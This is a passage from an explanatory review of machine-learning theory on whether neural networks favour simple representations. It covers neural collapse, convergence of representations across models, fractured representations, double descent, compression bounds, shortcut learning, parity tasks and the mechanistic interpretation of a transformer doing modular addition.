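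The reason is again repeated multiplication. If a matrix has a fixed overall size, concentrating it in fewer directions makes each direction stronger, and the advantage compounds from layer to layer. With ten classes and four linear layers, placing the class means evenly around a circle uses two directions instead of nine, which makes the scores (9/2)² ≈ 20 times as large overall. Neighbouring classes are much closer together on the circle, so the margin is about 12 times smaller relative to the size of the scores, but it is still about 1.6 times as large in absolute terms. Garrod and colleagues proved that, under some symmetry conditions, the circle becomes the best arrangement as the number of layers grows without limit.

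Garrod and colleagues also explain why neural collapse is nonetheless common. In wide networks with random starting weights, early training pushes towards higher rank, and so towards collapse. Depth and width therefore affect the representation's rank in opposite ways. They suspect that the low-rank arrangements generalise worse, because they raise the network's confidence at the expense of separating the classes. This need not conflict with the gains on CIFAR and ImageNet, since a representation can have too many or too few directions for its task.

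Neural collapse does not prove that a network has found something simple about its images. The simplified model leaves out the images, so it predicts the same simple arrangement even for random labels. The layers before the last would then have to do something very complicated to bring unrelated images together.

Neural collapse with K classes also requires a layer of at least K − 1 neurons, because K evenly spread class means do not fit in fewer dimensions. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2023 that other arrangements give the best margin in smaller layers. If we treat each possible next token as a class, the smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 classes but only 768 neurons in its last hidden layer, so full collapse is geometrically impossible.

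Full collapse would make a language model's predictions worse, even if the model had more room for its activations. "Tea" may be the likeliest word after both "a cup of" and "a pot of", but "paint" is much more plausible after the second. If the activations for both phrases collapsed to a single point, the model would have to give "paint" the same probability after both. The same phrase also has different continuations in the training text, so the loss never approaches zero as it does for an image classifier. Language models should therefore show at most parts of the pattern.

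### Do large models share a representation?

If training favours simple representations, and few simple ones fit the data, separately trained networks might end up with similar ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening. It gives three reasons to expect large models to converge: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to compute the best of them, and deep networks are biased towards simple fits, more strongly the bigger they are. The shared representation would be a statistical model of the world from which both images and text arise.

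One study compared networks by checking whether they place the same inputs close together. For each photograph, it listed the ten others with the most similar activations in each network. If four photographs appear on both lists, the score is 0.4, and the two networks' alignment is the average score over many photographs. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were more aligned with each other than those that performed badly.

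Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. Alignment rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text, although the language models had learned from text alone. The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. This is far above chance, since two unrelated representations of 1,000 items would share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours, but it is still far below full agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the scores, which fits another limit they acknowledge, that representations cannot fully converge if one kind of data lacks information that the other contains.

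None of these comparisons isolates the effect of simplicity. Models trained on similar data for similar purposes could become alike even if training had no preference for simple solutions. The claim that the bias grows with size also needs qualifying. Extra layers lower the effective rank, but in the model that Garrod and colleagues studied, extra width raises it.

Size can also distort the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models look more alike even if they have nothing in common. One comes from width. If two unrelated layers of 1,000 neurons each are measured on 1,001 inputs, the correlation between a neuron in one and a neuron in the other will be close to zero, and its square will average about 1/1,000. But there are a million such pairs, so the squares add up to about 1,000. Measures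 that use all the pairs, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), are therefore well above zero even for unrelated layers, and rise as layers get wider. Nearest-neighbour scores are barely affected.

Depth causes the other distortion, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

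Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its activations for a photograph of a dog might be paired with the other model's activations for a bridge. They repeated the full comparison, including the search for the best layer, on many shuffles and counted only similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. Inputs that were near each other in one model still tended to be near each other in another, including across images and text, but the distances between them did not match. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

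Later work has disputed what the correction shows. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting a maximum over layers can remove the global trend, which would leave global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it in what they compare, as well as in whether they are local or global. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that different measures give inconsistent results.

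Shared architecture may account for some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 of trained models. Since random models have learned nothing, their similarity probably comes from their architecture, though CKA's above-zero baseline might contribute. Among the trained models, similarity was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and was concentrated in the layers that process the input. Models may therefore encode a question similarly but work out the answer differently.

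*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection. It accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of their data, but denies that this would establish a single reality behind it, because they might share spurious correlations instead. The question of simplicity requires only the weaker claim that models converge on a shared statistical model. The evidence that they share neighbourhoods is fairly good, but two networks can do so without either being simple.

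### Two networks that draw the same skull

The strongest evidence against assuming that training produces simple representations comes from networks that compute the same function but represent it differently. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Each hidden neuron's activations also form a picture, which makes the representation unusually easy to inspect.

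One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that generated those pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections, so a skull could emerge without anyone aiming for it. Kumar and colleagues made the other network by rearranging the evolved one into ordinary layers without changing what it computed, replacing its weights with random ones, and training it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull picture.

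The two networks' outputs look identical, but their hidden layers differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network uses only 24 distinct activation patterns. In the trained network, the hidden neurons show irregular, finely detailed patches, and the two sides of the face match only in the output layer.

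The two networks also respond differently to small changes in their weights. Adjusting a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, adjusting any weight just distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this network's representation fractured because it splits a single regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, into disconnected pieces. They also call it entangled because features that should be independent interfere with each other.

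If each neuron mixes several features, an orderly representation can look disordered when neurons are viewed one at a time. Kumar and colleagues tested this by examining combinations of neurons and by changing many weights at once in random directions, and the trained network still looked disordered. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images, and the disorder persisted in networks trained with only ReLU neurons.

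The cause of the difference is less clear, because the networks differ in more than the algorithm. The evolved network grew gradually, and its ancestors were symmetric long before they resembled a skull. Its history may also give it an advantage in the weight test. Users could keep breeding a picture only if small changes to its network produced other interesting pictures, whereas gradient descent optimized only the colours of the pixels. In an earlier study, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. Aiming at a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

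Gradient descent can learn more symmetric patterns when a network is wired differently. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse connections of an evolved network, randomised its other weights and retrained it. Some hidden neurons then developed symmetric patterns. In another network, they repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and retrained the rest. This cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect, so the number of weights alone cannot explain it.

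Do and colleagues scored networks by changing one weight at a time and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and was lower in shallower and deeper networks. Extra layers may reduce the number of directions in a representation, but they don't reliably make it better organised.

Sheppard and colleagues instead added a penalty to the loss. They trained a second, small network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor. In networks that drew a butterfly, the penalty made the hidden patterns more symmetric, though not from every random start. It also made the networks draw the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

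They also tried the compression penalty on a small transformer learning division in modular arithmetic, a task known for grokking, in which a network succeeds on new examples only late in training. With an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, the transformer took a median of 98,000 steps to solve new problems. Adding the best version of the compression penalty cut this to 8,000. Without the weight penalty, the compression penalty cut the median from about 1.26 million steps to 11,000, though two of the eight runs with it never succeeded. In this task at least, ordinary training was slow to find a regular representation that also worked better on new data.

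### Does this apply to larger networks?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are fractured too, but their evidence is much weaker. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, in three attempts at each. The researchers infer that it used different procedures for the two sums. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. However, it tended to change "am" to "are" after replacing "I", so a single procedure for replacing items, combined with a strong bias toward grammatical sentences, could produce the same errors.

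Studies of networks' internal workings provide better support. Researchers trained a transformer on moves from the board game Othello, and it learned to track the state of the board. Closer analysis showed that it did this with many narrow rules for particular squares instead of one general rule. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a similar collection of rules, each applying only to a limited range of numbers. These results fit the idea of fracture, but they do not establish how common it is.

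Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found the opposite in small transformers. They generated each token by combining the outputs of five independent hidden processes, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. Each process has three basic states, so there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. To predict the next token, a model could track the probabilities of all the combinations together, which takes 242 dimensions because the probabilities must add up to 1, or it could track each process separately, which takes two dimensions per process, or ten in all.

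Before training, it took about 100 directions to account for 95% of the variance in the activations. After training it took 11, and the parts for different processes were nearly at right angles to one another. The main experiments used a network too narrow to hold a joint representation of the processes, but a network four times as wide gave similar results. The transformers also favored separate parts when this made their predictions worse. When Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, tracking the processes separately lost useful information, but the transformers still began with about ten dimensions and used more only later in training, if the noise was strong enough. Shai and colleagues see this as "reason for representational optimism".

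The training data may explain much of the difference between these transformers and the skull network. The five processes vary independently, so the transformer's training data contains their outputs in many combinations, and the transformer can predict well by tracking them separately. The skull network's data contains only one skull, whose mouth never opens while the eyes stay the same, so nothing in the data shows that the mouth and the eyes are separate features. Text and photographs fall between these cases, because common things appear in many combinations and rare ones in very few. If this explanation is right, a large model could have a well-organised representation of everyday arithmetic and a fractured one of an obscure specialty. Kumar and colleagues propose testing this directly by training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and checking whether it ever begins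 to represent the symmetry that all of them share.

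## Does a preference for simplicity explain why networks generalise, and when does it mislead?

Overparameterised networks can fit their training data exactly and still do well on new data, and many researchers attribute this to a preference for simple fits. But this preference helps only if the simple fits are also accurate on new data, which depends on the data as well as the network.

### Fitting meaningless labels

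In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took a standard collection of images and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a horse might count as a ship. Nothing in a picture could help anyone predict such a label. Popular image classifiers nonetheless fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and the same networks classified new images well when trained on the real labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues summarise the result in a table like this one:

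| Training labels | Error on training images | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Real | low | low |
| Random | low | high |

Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training error and test error for a model class of low capacity. A network with more weights than training images has a very large model class, and the random-label results show that the part of it that training can reach also has high capacity. With ten possible labels, a network trained on random labels will get about 90% of new images wrong. If training could reach only a class of low capacity, the network would also have got about 90% of its training images wrong, but it got almost none wrong.

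Explicit regularisation was not responsible either. Zhang's group switched off weight decay, dropout (which disables randomly chosen neurons during training) and data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the images). The networks still did well on new images, though slightly worse than before.

Noisy labels create a more general problem for the classical guarantees. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong in both the training data and the new data. Even the best possible classifier will then have a 10% error rate when measured against the new labels. A network that fits its training data exactly has no training error, so the gap between its training error and its error on new data is at least 10 percentage points, however many training examples there are. No theorem that guarantees a small gap can apply to this network, even if it is nearly as accurate as the best classifier.

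### Error that falls twice

In the textbook trade-off, error on new data first falls as a model grows, because the model can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues enlarged neural networks, decision trees and combinations of models well beyond the size at which error starts to rise. Error peaked near the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

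Two training examples are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and a third input, x₃, is irrelevant. The first example has inputs (1, 1, 1) and the answer 2. The second has inputs (1, 1.01, −1), and a measurement error has changed its answer from 2.01 to 2.1. We fit linear models that use none, one, two or all three of the inputs, and choose the smallest weights if several settings fit exactly. We then test each model on the new input (1, 0.5, 0), for which the right answer is 1.5.

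| Inputs used | Weights | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 1.5 |
| x₁ | 2.05 | 2.05 | 0.55 |
| x₁, x₂ | −8, 10 | −3 | 4.5 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.02, 1.03, −0.04 | 1.53 | 0.03 |

With two weights, only one setting fits both examples, and the small measurement error makes that setting extreme. With three weights, infinitely many settings fit. The smallest, which gradient descent from zero would also find, fits the measurement error with a tiny weight on the irrelevant input.

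The improvement depends on the right rule having small weights. If the right rule had been −8x₁ + 10x₂, both recorded answers would have been correct, the two-weight model would have been exactly right, and the three-weight model would have been wrong by 4.5.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces double descent back to work from 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model and with ResNet-18s of increasing width. In both, the number of directions in which the data determine the weights rises until the interpolation threshold and then falls. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that, for several of the methods Belkin's group tested, the second descent disappears if one measures model size by effective parameters, but they did not address deep networks.

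### A large model class with a preference

Wilson's explanation of both results is that a model can be able to fit anything and still favour simple fits. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard restriction on what the model can express. One example is a polynomial trained to minimise

misfit + w₀² + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …,

where wⱼ is the weight on xʲ and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a weight of 1 costs 2 on x but 32,768 on x¹⁵, so the polynomial uses high powers only if the data require them. With a penalty of this kind, a polynomial of degree 150 gave reasonable fits to both simple and complicated curves, and could also fit pure noise perfectly. In another test, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as an unpenalised one of degree 2 or 15, on three different curves and with every amount of training data.

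Wilson also describes a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that is not a neural network, that fitted CIFAR-10 images exactly even though some were mislabelled. Its accuracy on new images was reasonable and fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew. Models other than deep networks can therefore also fit noise and still generalise.

For a formal guarantee, Wilson relies on compression bounds. Before seeing the data, one chooses a way of encoding functions as files. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

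true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where C is the length of the function's file in bits and n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and a probability of 95%, the square root has these values:

| Length of the file | Added to the training error |
|---|---|
| 2,000 bits | 12 percentage points |
| 20,000 bits | 37 percentage points |
| 166,000 bits | 107 percentage points |

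The number of weights affects the bound only through the length of the file that stores the network. At the usual 32 bits each, a million weights take 32 million bits, which makes the bound useless, but a trained network may compress to a much shorter file. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this type to show that a network with millions of weights would misclassify at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 images, with at least 95% probability. Random guessing would misclassify 90%.

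Compression bounds also distinguish real labels from random ones. Recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised them cannot be compressed much below that size. The bound on its error is then above 100%, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing useful. Capacity can't distinguish the two cases, because the model class is the same in both.

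Wilson adds that larger networks often compress better after training than smaller ones, which may be why extra weights help. Wilson's explanation is that solutions that generalise well take up a larger share of the possible weight settings as a network grows, so the optimiser plays only a minor role. Later tests of this volume hypothesis have had mixed results.

### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training may favour functions with a low norm or a short description, but argue that this does not yet explain generalisation. The classical theorems relate the capacity of a model class to the gap between training error and true error, wherever the data come from. Under the newer explanation, individual functions count as simple if they have a certain property, and are therefore expected to do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem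 that supports this inference. Without one, the explanation depends on assuming that functions of the chosen kind suit the data, an assumption that tends to be missed when those functions are called simple.

In the example with three inputs, this assumption is that the right rule has small weights. It holds if the right rule is x₁ + x₂ but fails if it is −8x₁ + 10x₂, and which rule is right cannot be determined from the two training examples.

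Compression bounds connect simplicity to generalisation for single functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short files in the chosen encoding. If an encoding gave short files to wildly irregular functions instead, the bound would still be valid, but none of those functions would fit ordinary data. The connection to generalisation therefore depends on an assumption about the learning problem. Lotfi's group make such an assumption when they appeal to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets.

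This seems right, but the bounds are still useful. Once researchers have found a short file that fits 50,000 labels, they no longer need to assume that one exists. The guarantee then follows if the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases. Researchers can therefore use the bound to certify that a particular network generalises, but it does not explain why the labels of real photographs have a short description.

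Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to justify the assumption. One is to claim that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for example, has proposed as a basic principle of induction that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim hard to believe. One could cite the success of machine learning as evidence for it, but then the claim could not also explain that success.

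Another possibility is that people make datasets simple when they choose, classify and standardise what goes into them. This is plausible for photographs sorted into ten categories, but less so for text from the internet, which developers collect with much less preparation.

The remaining option is to give up on a general principle and look for assumptions that hold in particular domains. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a retreat, because classical theory offers guarantees that do not depend on the domain. But researchers can test such assumptions by examining the data.

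### Structure in photographs

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, develop an account of this local kind for images. They find it plausible that gradient descent favours functions with a low norm, but deny that this explains why the preference helps networks generalise. They think it helps because of the statistics of images.

Their main evidence comes from photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey state park in the 1990s. Ruderman and Bialek measured the power, or the amount of variation in brightness, at each spatial frequency k, from broad patches to fine detail. The power was proportional to 1/k^1.81, so doubling the frequency cut it about 3.5-fold. The photographs also had the same statistics at different magnifications. Averaging the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32 left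 the shape of the contrast distribution unchanged. Turning every pixel black or white changed the exponent only from 1.81 to 1.80.

Ruderman explained this with an imaginary world of overlapping cardboard shapes, each painted a single shade of grey. Two nearby points usually lie on the same shape and so have the same brightness, which jumps only at the edges. If the apparent sizes of the shapes follow a suitable distribution, zooming in or out does not change the image statistics. Batterman and Woodward argue that low-norm functions joined at abrupt boundaries approximate such images well. They add that few photographs are ambiguous between classes such as cat and dog, so most of the data lie away from class boundaries.

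The observation about ambiguous photographs may matter more for generalisation. A photograph is smooth if its brightness changes slowly from one pixel to the next, and a classifier is smooth if its output changes slowly from one photograph to another. Neither implies the other. Batterman and Woodward point out that statistics about pairs of pixels are enough to separate objects but not to tell dogs from cats. They argue that networks classify images by learning correlations among three or more pixels. Their account implies that learning may fail on data without such structure.

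### Shortcuts

A network may settle for a simple pattern even when the data contain a more accurate but more complex one. Harshay Shah and colleagues studied this in 2020, measuring a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces the best boundary between the classes needs. Suppose one number in the input is negative for class A and positive for class B, with 5% exceptions. Another number lies between −1 and 1 for class A and outside that range for class B, with no exceptions. The first feature's boundary needs one piece and the second's needs two, so a network with a strong enough bias towards simplicity would use the first and misclassify 5% of cases, even though the second would classify them all correctly.

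*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) summarises a finding by Shah's group that networks can rely on the simplest feature alone, even when a more complicated one predicts the label better. This can hurt generalisation, and it makes networks more vulnerable when the data change or when someone alters an input to cause an error. Common remedies, such as combining several networks, did little to help.

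Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, proposed a way to predict when a network will abandon such a shortcut. They suggest that a network behaves roughly as if it were choosing the rule with the lowest total cost:

bits to describe the rule + number of examples × bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained.

Suppose that colour gives the right label 75% of the time and shape 97% of the time. By the standard formula for information, the colour rule leaves 0.81 bits per label unexplained and the shape rule 0.19. If the shape rule takes 3,000 more bits to describe, it becomes cheaper once there are more than

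3,000 / (0.81 − 0.19),

or a little under 5,000 examples. If colour were right 90% of the time, the change would come only at nearly 11,000 examples. A better shortcut therefore lasts longer.

Marty and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. Each image also had a watermark along the right-hand edge, drawn from a set of patterns that a network would have to memorise. To estimate how hard each rule was to learn, the researchers trained networks on images in which only one feature predicted the label and added up the extra loss before learning levelled off. To see which feature an ordinary network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy.

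As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to the digit's shape, as predicted. In other experiments, they switched from shape to a watermark, which predicted the training labels better but would not help with images from a source that used different watermarks. More data can therefore stop networks from relying on one unreliable clue and lead them to rely on another. Across all configurations, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

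The correlation is high, but "simple" here means that this kind of network learns the rule from few examples. The experiment shows that measurements of how hard each feature is to learn alone can predict which one the network will rely on when several are available. It does not show that networks favour rules that are short in some neutral language. Real networks also switched gradually from one feature to another, partly because they can use two at once. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that features in practical tasks may overlap much more than colour, shape and watermark do.

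### Tasks that need a different bias

Some tasks offer no shortcut but require an irregular function. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such tasks in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by letting a computer design the activation function. They described the function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. If a task suits the bias of ReLU networks, this search should yield little improvement.

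This happened on four standard image datasets. Networks with learned activation functions were hardly more accurate than networks with ReLU, and a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, which is already widely used. The results changed when the networks had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a handwritten seven, instead of choosing among ten categories. Learned activation functions were then clearly better, and networks that computed more complex functions tended to be more accurate.

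Teney and colleagues measured complexity by following a network's output along a straight path between two training inputs and adding up the sizes of all its changes. An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, while one that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again scores 3.

They also tested 16 sets of tabular data, such as spreadsheets with dates and categories. A small change in one column of such data, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer a lot. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which can make sharp cuts on single columns. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and applying a separate one to each column sometimes put the networks ahead. However, not every table needed a complex function, and ReLU did quite well on some.

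The largest differences came from 22 tasks based on simple mathematical operations. Networks using a single activation function learned from all 22 tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for networks using ReLU. On modular addition, networks with a learned activation function reached the solution about ten times faster, and grokking almost disappeared.

A further test concerned shortcuts. As in the test by Zhang, Li and colleagues, each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either half was enough to classify it. On test images where only the photograph was informative, ReLU networks scored no better than the 10% expected by chance. An activation function learned for this purpose made networks use the photographs more, but with enough training they again relied mainly on the digits.

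These comparisons somewhat favour the learned activation functions, because the researchers tuned them for each task and chose tasks they expected to be difficult for ReLU. The networks were also small. Complexity does not fully explain the results either, since networks that computed equally complex functions differed in accuracy on one collection of images. But the experiments show that the usual bias towards simplicity is a design choice that suits image classification particularly well, which fits Batterman and Woodward's emphasis on the data.

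### Parity and noise

Parity tasks let researchers control exactly how complicated the right answer is. Paren trained transformers and plain multilayer networks on strings of d bits, where the label was the parity of a hidden half of the bits. When d was 16, both kinds of network learned the rule perfectly from 8,000 of the 65,536 possible strings.

A preference for short descriptions could explain this success, but a preference for low sensitivity cannot, because such a parity is about as sensitive as a random table.

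More data did not always help the transformers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 18-bit strings, where guessing would score 50%. In the last column, the number of training steps grew in proportion to the number of examples.

| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, proportional steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 49.4 |
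| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100 |

With 2,400 examples, the transformers memorised the training data. With 80,000, they could not fit even the training data in 10,000 steps, but they learned the rule perfectly when trained for longer. The two budgets are the same for 8,000 examples, so the difference of about five points in that row roughly indicates how much results vary between runs.

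Paren then trained networks on strings that each contained five weak features, short parities that matched the label 60% of the time, and one strong feature, a longer parity that always matched it. If the errors of the weak features are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both multilayer networks and transformers fitted about 99.9% of the training data but had trouble using the strong feature once it had 10 or more bits. When the weak features were only two bits long, they had this trouble only when the strong feature had 14 bits. With a fresh batch of examples at every step, which makes memorising impossible, the multilayer networks improved, but the transformers often did worse.

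Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, which also made them better at ignoring wrong labels. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights as multilayer networks of the same width setting, and the two kinds of network used different learning rates and regularisation.

Noise in the inputs can cause a different failure. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks trained on noisy strings of bits would still learn the rule that applies to clean ones. They computed the labels from clean strings, then flipped some of the bits at random before training. Suppose the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and each bit has a 25% chance of being flipped. When a network sees 111, there is only a 42% chance (0.75³) that the original was 111,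 so the best guess is 0. On noisy strings, always answering 0 is right 87.5% of the time, and the true rule 85.5%. A network that minimises its error on these strings will therefore learn to always answer 0, although the true rule would be perfect on clean strings.

Parity does not have this problem. If the label is the parity of four bits and each bit has a 10% chance of being flipped, the parity of the noisy bits is right 70% of the time. Any rule that ignores one of the four bits does no better than chance. Transformers often learned parity rules from noisy strings, more often than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. Transformers also learned majority votes among an odd number of bits. At modest levels of noise, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs.

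Peters and colleagues then tried 3,200 random rules that depended on five to eight bits. Transformers usually failed to learn the true rule, though their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible. For these rules, the most accurate predictor on noisy strings was never more sensitive than the true rule and was usually less sensitive. The failure might therefore be due to the noise alone, since even a learner with no preference for simplicity would be most accurate on noisy strings if it chose that predictor.

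To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a rule for which a much less sensitive alternative was almost exactly as accurate on noisy strings. Transformers learned the alternative. LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training data. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true rule, but only within a narrow range of reward strengths. The reward did not generally help with a majority vote among four bits, where the simpler predictor was much more accurate than the true rule on noisy strings. Removing a preference for simplicity can help a network choose between two equally good fits, but it cannot make up for training data that favour the wrong one.

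## Does learning something simple make a network readable?

Even if a network has learned a simple function, a person inspecting it sees only tables of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from those numbers, and the activations they produce, how the network computes its answers. One of their clearest successes was explaining how a small trained network adds numbers.

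### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a transformer trained to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 = 120, so the answer is 7. The network had a single layer with 512 hidden neurons and about 227,000 weights in all. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

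The function takes one short line of Python, but the network computes it differently, by treating numbers as angles. A clock face does the same for hours: three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hand has gone past the top. The network turns each number n into the angle wn, where

w = 2πk / 113,

and k, the frequency, is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines those of the two inputs, a and b, with the identities that schools teach, such as

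cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, which makes the angle w(a + b − c) a whole number of turns.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. For 100 + 20, they give these scores to the right answer, 7, and to two wrong ones:

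| Frequency k | Score of 7 | Score of 8 | Score of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The table weights the frequencies equally, while the real network gives some more weight than others. At frequency 14, the answer 15 is almost indistinguishable from 7, but the other frequencies separate the two.

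### Finding the algorithm in the weights

The network learned to use sines and cosines without being programmed to. Nanda and colleagues first noticed that its activations rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs changed. They then took the weights that encode the inputs and applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six frequencies stood out, and the later parts of the network used five of them.

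The rest of the network fitted the same description. The weight matrix from the hidden neurons to the outputs had a rank of about 10, with one sine and one cosine for each frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the neuron's variation.

A pattern in the weights might not affect the network's answers, so the researchers tested this by changing the network. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

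The same analysis helped to explain grokking. This network got new examples right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, but it had built the general method before its accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies at different points in training. After about 1,400 passes, this began to hurt performance on the training examples more and more, so the network was already shifting from memorised answers to the circular method. Its loss on new examples stayed flat until about pass 9,400. Over the next 4,600 passes, weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed what remained of the memorised answers, and the loss on new examples suddenly dropped.

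This is a very favourable case, because the function is short and the representation is orderly, unlike the fractured one in the network that drew a skull. The method also needs only ten directions in a network with 128 available at its narrowest point. Reading the network still took what Nanda and colleagues call "significant amounts of manual effort", and it depended on choosing the right mathematical tool, a Fourier transform. Anyone can simplify the million-weight linear network by multiplying its matrices, but there is no equally general procedure for choosing the right tool here.

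How simple a network looks can depend on the tool used to analyze it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a transformer that learned to multiply modulo 113 does so by adding discrete logarithms. Under a version of the Fourier transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out in its weights. Under the ordinary Fourier transform, which suits addition, the weights seem to use every frequency, which suggests a messier method than the one for addition.

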